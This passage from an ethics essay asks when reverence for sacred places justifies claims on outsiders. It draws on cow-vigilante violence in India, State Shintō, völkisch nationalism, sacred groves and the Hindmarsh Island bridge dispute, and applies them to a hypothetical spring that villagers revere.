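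The attacks have continued. In January 2026 a mob in Balasore, in eastern India, beat Sheikh Makandar Mohammed, a 28-year-old helper on a cattle van, and he died in hospital. Police opened a case under the new provision, according to Telegraph India's *Muslim youth dies after alleged cow vigilante assault in Balasore*. In June a court in Madhya Pradesh gave life sentences for a 2022 killing, according to Pahwa (2026), *'Extreme Brutality'*. Accounts of what seems to be the same case disagree on whether the court sentenced seven men or fourteen. Kumar (2026), in *After convicting a lynch mob, a judge becomes communal campaign's target*, describes a campaign against the judge. In August police opened a case against six people after a complaint that cow vigilantes had beaten a Dalit man (Dalits are at the bottom of the caste order) and his son and forced dung into the father's mouth, according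 to the Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam (2026).

Some of this violence has little to do with cows. Sehgal reports that in 2024 police in Moradabad arrested a local leader of a Hindu nationalist group after a man said he had been paid to steal and slaughter a cow to frame someone the leader had a grudge against. A person who believed cows were sacred would be unlikely to arrange this. Vigilantes also misidentify people. In August 2024 a gang chased and shot Aryan Mishra, a 19-year-old Hindu, because they mistook him for a Muslim cattle trader, according to TRT World's *India's Hindu right-wing unleashed a monster. Now it is out of control*.

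This kind of protection can also harm cows. TRT World's 2019 article *Mob kills man in new cow lynching in India* reports that farmers had begun abandoning old and sick cows because they feared prosecution or violence if they sold them for slaughter. It adds that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had condemned the attacks, though his opponents said his party's rise had emboldened the attackers.

A cow can feel pain, so the case for her moral standing is much stronger than the case for the spring's. But even if everyone agreed that cows matter, that would not justify killing a van driver's helper. The harm comes from letting one group's reverence override another group's basic rights, which Warren's principle of respect forbids.

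### Sacred land and national rank

Governments and nationalist movements have also used beliefs about sacred land to rank people. After 1868 Japan's new rulers brought Shintō shrines under state control and taught that the emperor descended from the sun goddess Amaterasu. Fukansai Habian had mocked this idea of descent from the Sun more than two centuries earlier, but by 1940 such criticism was dangerous. The historian Tsuda Sōkichi, who had questioned the ancient stories about the gods, lost his university post, and a court convicted him of insulting the imperial family.

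Japan's 1889 constitution promised freedom of religion, so officials called Shinto shrine rites a civic duty rather than a religious practice. In colonial Korea, they made pupils and Christian congregations attend the rites and jailed pastors who refused. Those pastors still considered attendance an act of worship.

State Shintō did not protect local sacred places. From 1906 the Japanese government merged village shrines into larger ones, abolishing tens of thousands, and people cut down many of the surrounding groves. The naturalist Minakata Kumagusu campaigned against the mergers. Villagers who revered a particular wood and officials who revered the nation could both call themselves followers of Shintō but want opposite things. The Allied occupation ended state support for the shrines in December 1945.

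In Germany, *völkisch* writers (from *Volk*, a people) taught from the late nineteenth century that a people's soul grew out of its landscape and ancestry. *The Crisis of German Ideology* (1964), by the historian George Mosse, describes how these writers called Germans deep because they came from misty forests, and Jews shallow because they came from the desert. Their ideas about blood and soil helped prepare the way for Nazism. Some of them also revived the worship of old Germanic gods, but the belief that gods lived in the land did far less harm than the belief that the land belonged by nature to one race. Paganism had few followers. About 95% of Germans still belonged to a Protestant or Catholic church in 1939, and Hitler had ridiculed the pagan revivalists in *Mein Kampf*.

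Some modern pagan groups that worship the Germanic gods limit membership by ancestry. In 2016, many other groups signed Declaration 127, a statement refusing to work with the best-known group that does this.

The villagers who say the spring is their ancestor are asking the engineers not to disturb it. Their claim can sound like völkisch nationalism because both tie a people to a place by descent, but the nationalists wanted their neighbours to leave the country. The villagers' claim would become like the nationalists' if they said that families without the right ancestors had no place in the valley.

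### Groves and moa

In 1991 the conservation biologist Kent Redford criticised the assumption, sometimes made by admirers of Indigenous peoples, that anyone who reveres nature will conserve it. He called this the myth of the "ecologically noble savage". The anthropologists Eric Alden Smith and Mark Wishnie later suggested that a practice counts as conservation only if it prevents or reduces damage and people designed it to do so. A small population with simple tools may leave a forest intact without trying to, which would not count as conservation under this test.

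Sacred groves often pass at least the first part of this test. In the highlands of northern Ethiopia, where farmers have cleared most of the native forest, many surviving patches surround Orthodox churches. In Kodagu, a coffee-growing district in southern India, Shonil Bhagwat and colleagues reported in 2005 that threatened trees were more abundant in sacred groves than in a nearby state reserve, though trees found only in that region did better in the reserve. The groves also lost more than half their area between 1905 and 1985. Reverence seems to have helped, but not enough to keep out coffee and other uses of the land. People may also have chosen groves in places that were already unusual or hard to farm, which would weaken the comparison.

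People can do great damage to land that their descendants regard as kin, as happened in early New Zealand. Polynesian settlers arrived in about the thirteenth century. Within roughly two hundred years, hunting had wiped out all nine species of moa, large flightless birds, and fires had cleared perhaps 40% of the forest. Studies of ancient DNA found no sign that moa had been declining before people came. A later Māori saying compares the loss of a people to the loss of the moa, and some scholars think that such losses encouraged the rules of guardianship that Māori developed. European settlers then cleared far more forest and brought predators that destroyed many other birds.

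None of this counts against present-day Māori claims to a river, just as the felling of medieval forests doesn't count against an English village's claim to its churchyard. The idealised picture puts those claims at risk because it makes rights depend on good behaviour that nobody asks of other owners. Tsosie describes peoples of the Pacific Northwest who combine detailed knowledge of salmon runs with duties to the salmon as a "people", but she notes that tribal governments often depend on jobs and revenue from mining. A tribe remains the rightful authority over its land even if it chooses a mine, though that choice may disappoint its admirers.

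### Who speaks for the island

Communities are also divided about what a sacred place requires. In the 1990s developers planned a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia, which the Ngarrindjeri people call Kumarangk. A group of Ngarrindjeri women said the bridge would damage a place connected with women's fertility, and that tradition forbade them to explain why to men. In 1994 the federal minister for Aboriginal affairs banned the bridge for 25 years. The women had put their secret knowledge in sealed envelopes marked for women only, so he decided without reading it.

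Other Ngarrindjeri women then said publicly that they had never heard of this tradition. A state royal commission concluded in 1995 that somebody had invented it to stop the bridge, though the women who had made the claim refused to give evidence. In 2001, after the bridge had opened, a federal judge who had heard from many of the people involved said he was not satisfied that the tradition was a fabrication. In 2010 the South Australian government accepted that it was genuine.

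It would have been unjust to assume that the women were lying or that the dissenters were acting for the developers. Not everyone in a community knows its restricted traditions, so one woman not knowing them was weak evidence against another who said she did. But if nobody may examine a claim, everyone else, including other members of the same people, has no way to challenge it. The minister could have asked a woman with relevant expertise to read the envelopes and question both groups in private. That might have shown how widely people held the belief and how old it was, but not whether the place had the power believers described.

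The same dispute could arise over the spring. If a village elder reported that the being wanted the road and a priestess reported that it did not, the engineers would have no independent way to consult it. The elected council could tell them what the village wanted, but a council can be wrong about its own traditions, and men or the families who own land beside the road may dominate it. The authority would do better to follow the village's own procedure for settling such questions, provided that members who disagree can speak safely and refuse to take part in the rites. Without those protections, deferring to the village may only strengthen the people who already control it.

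### Religion in the law

Some critics object to giving rights to nature because they think it brings religion into public policy. The American writer Wesley J. Smith, for example, has attacked the idea as a kind of mystical earth worship. Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives this objection some support, since it grants rights to "Nature, or Pacha Mama", an Andean earth goddess. Its preamble also invokes God.

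One reply is that many laws began in religion but now have reasons that anyone can assess. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Sunday closing laws in 1961 because a common day of rest had a secular purpose, even though the laws were originally religious. Likewise, a limit on river pollution can protect people who drink the water. That reason supports the limit, but not a statement in the same law that the river is a goddess.

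Tsosie argues that existing policy is not neutral, because American officials treat Western ideas about science and economics as suitable for public use but dismiss Indigenous ideas as private religious belief. *Countering Epistemic Injustice in the Law* makes a similar argument about property, that American and Canadian law imposed a Western understanding of land on peoples who had a different one. These arguments are a strong reply to anyone who thinks that treating a mountain as property needs no defence. But they don't show that the law should treat the mountain as a spiritual being, because the fact that one view was unfairly assumed is not evidence for the other.

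Secular language is not a reliable safeguard either. Article 48 of India's constitution directs the states to prohibit the slaughter of cows as part of organising farming on "modern and scientific lines", and Japanese officials called shrine worship a civic duty. What a law makes people do is therefore a better test than whether it mentions a god. Officials who must consider what a river means to a tribe have to understand a belief, whereas a child who must write in an examination that matter contains a life force has to affirm one, or at least pretend to.

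### What believers can ask of outsiders

A claim on outsiders is easier to defend when it costs them little, but cost is not enough to decide the matter. The villagers might make several requests:

| Request | What outsiders would have to do | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Take the road around the spring | Drive further | Defensible if patients can still reach care in time |
| Close the road for an hour during the first fruits | Wait, with ambulances exempt | Defensible, because the burden is small and nobody has to join in |
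| Teach local children about the being | Learn what the villagers believe | Defensible in a lesson on local beliefs, but not as hydrology |
| Make every driver leave a flower | Take part in worship | Indefensible, even though a flower costs almost nothing |
| Keep families with other ancestors out of the valley | Give up their homes | Indefensible, whatever the spring is |

The detour may burden outsiders far more than the flower does, but it leaves them free to think and worship as they like, so coercion should be considered separately from burden. Every law coerces somebody. The road authority, for example, would fine a contractor who dug up a protected spring. The important distinction is between laws that stop people from destroying something others revere and laws that force them to revere it too. Mill's rule against punishing people merely for offending believers supports this distinction.

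A history of dispossession can strengthen a claim. If the county seized the hillside from the villagers' grandparents, its ownership is a poor reason to ignore them, and the authority may owe them the land as well as a detour. Their loss would also explain why they can't move their ceremonies to a place they still control. But this history doesn't make it more likely that a being lives in the water, and it doesn't justify harming people who had nothing to do with the seizure. Nationalists also tell stories of conquest and humiliation, and even the true ones don't give anyone the right to beat a cattle trader.

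A claim is also more trustworthy when people can dissent from it without fear. Tsuda could not question the emperor's ancestry without losing his post, so public agreement with the official story was little evidence of what Japanese people thought. If a young villager can say that the spring is only water without being shunned by her neighbours, the engineers have better reason to believe that the others mean what they say.
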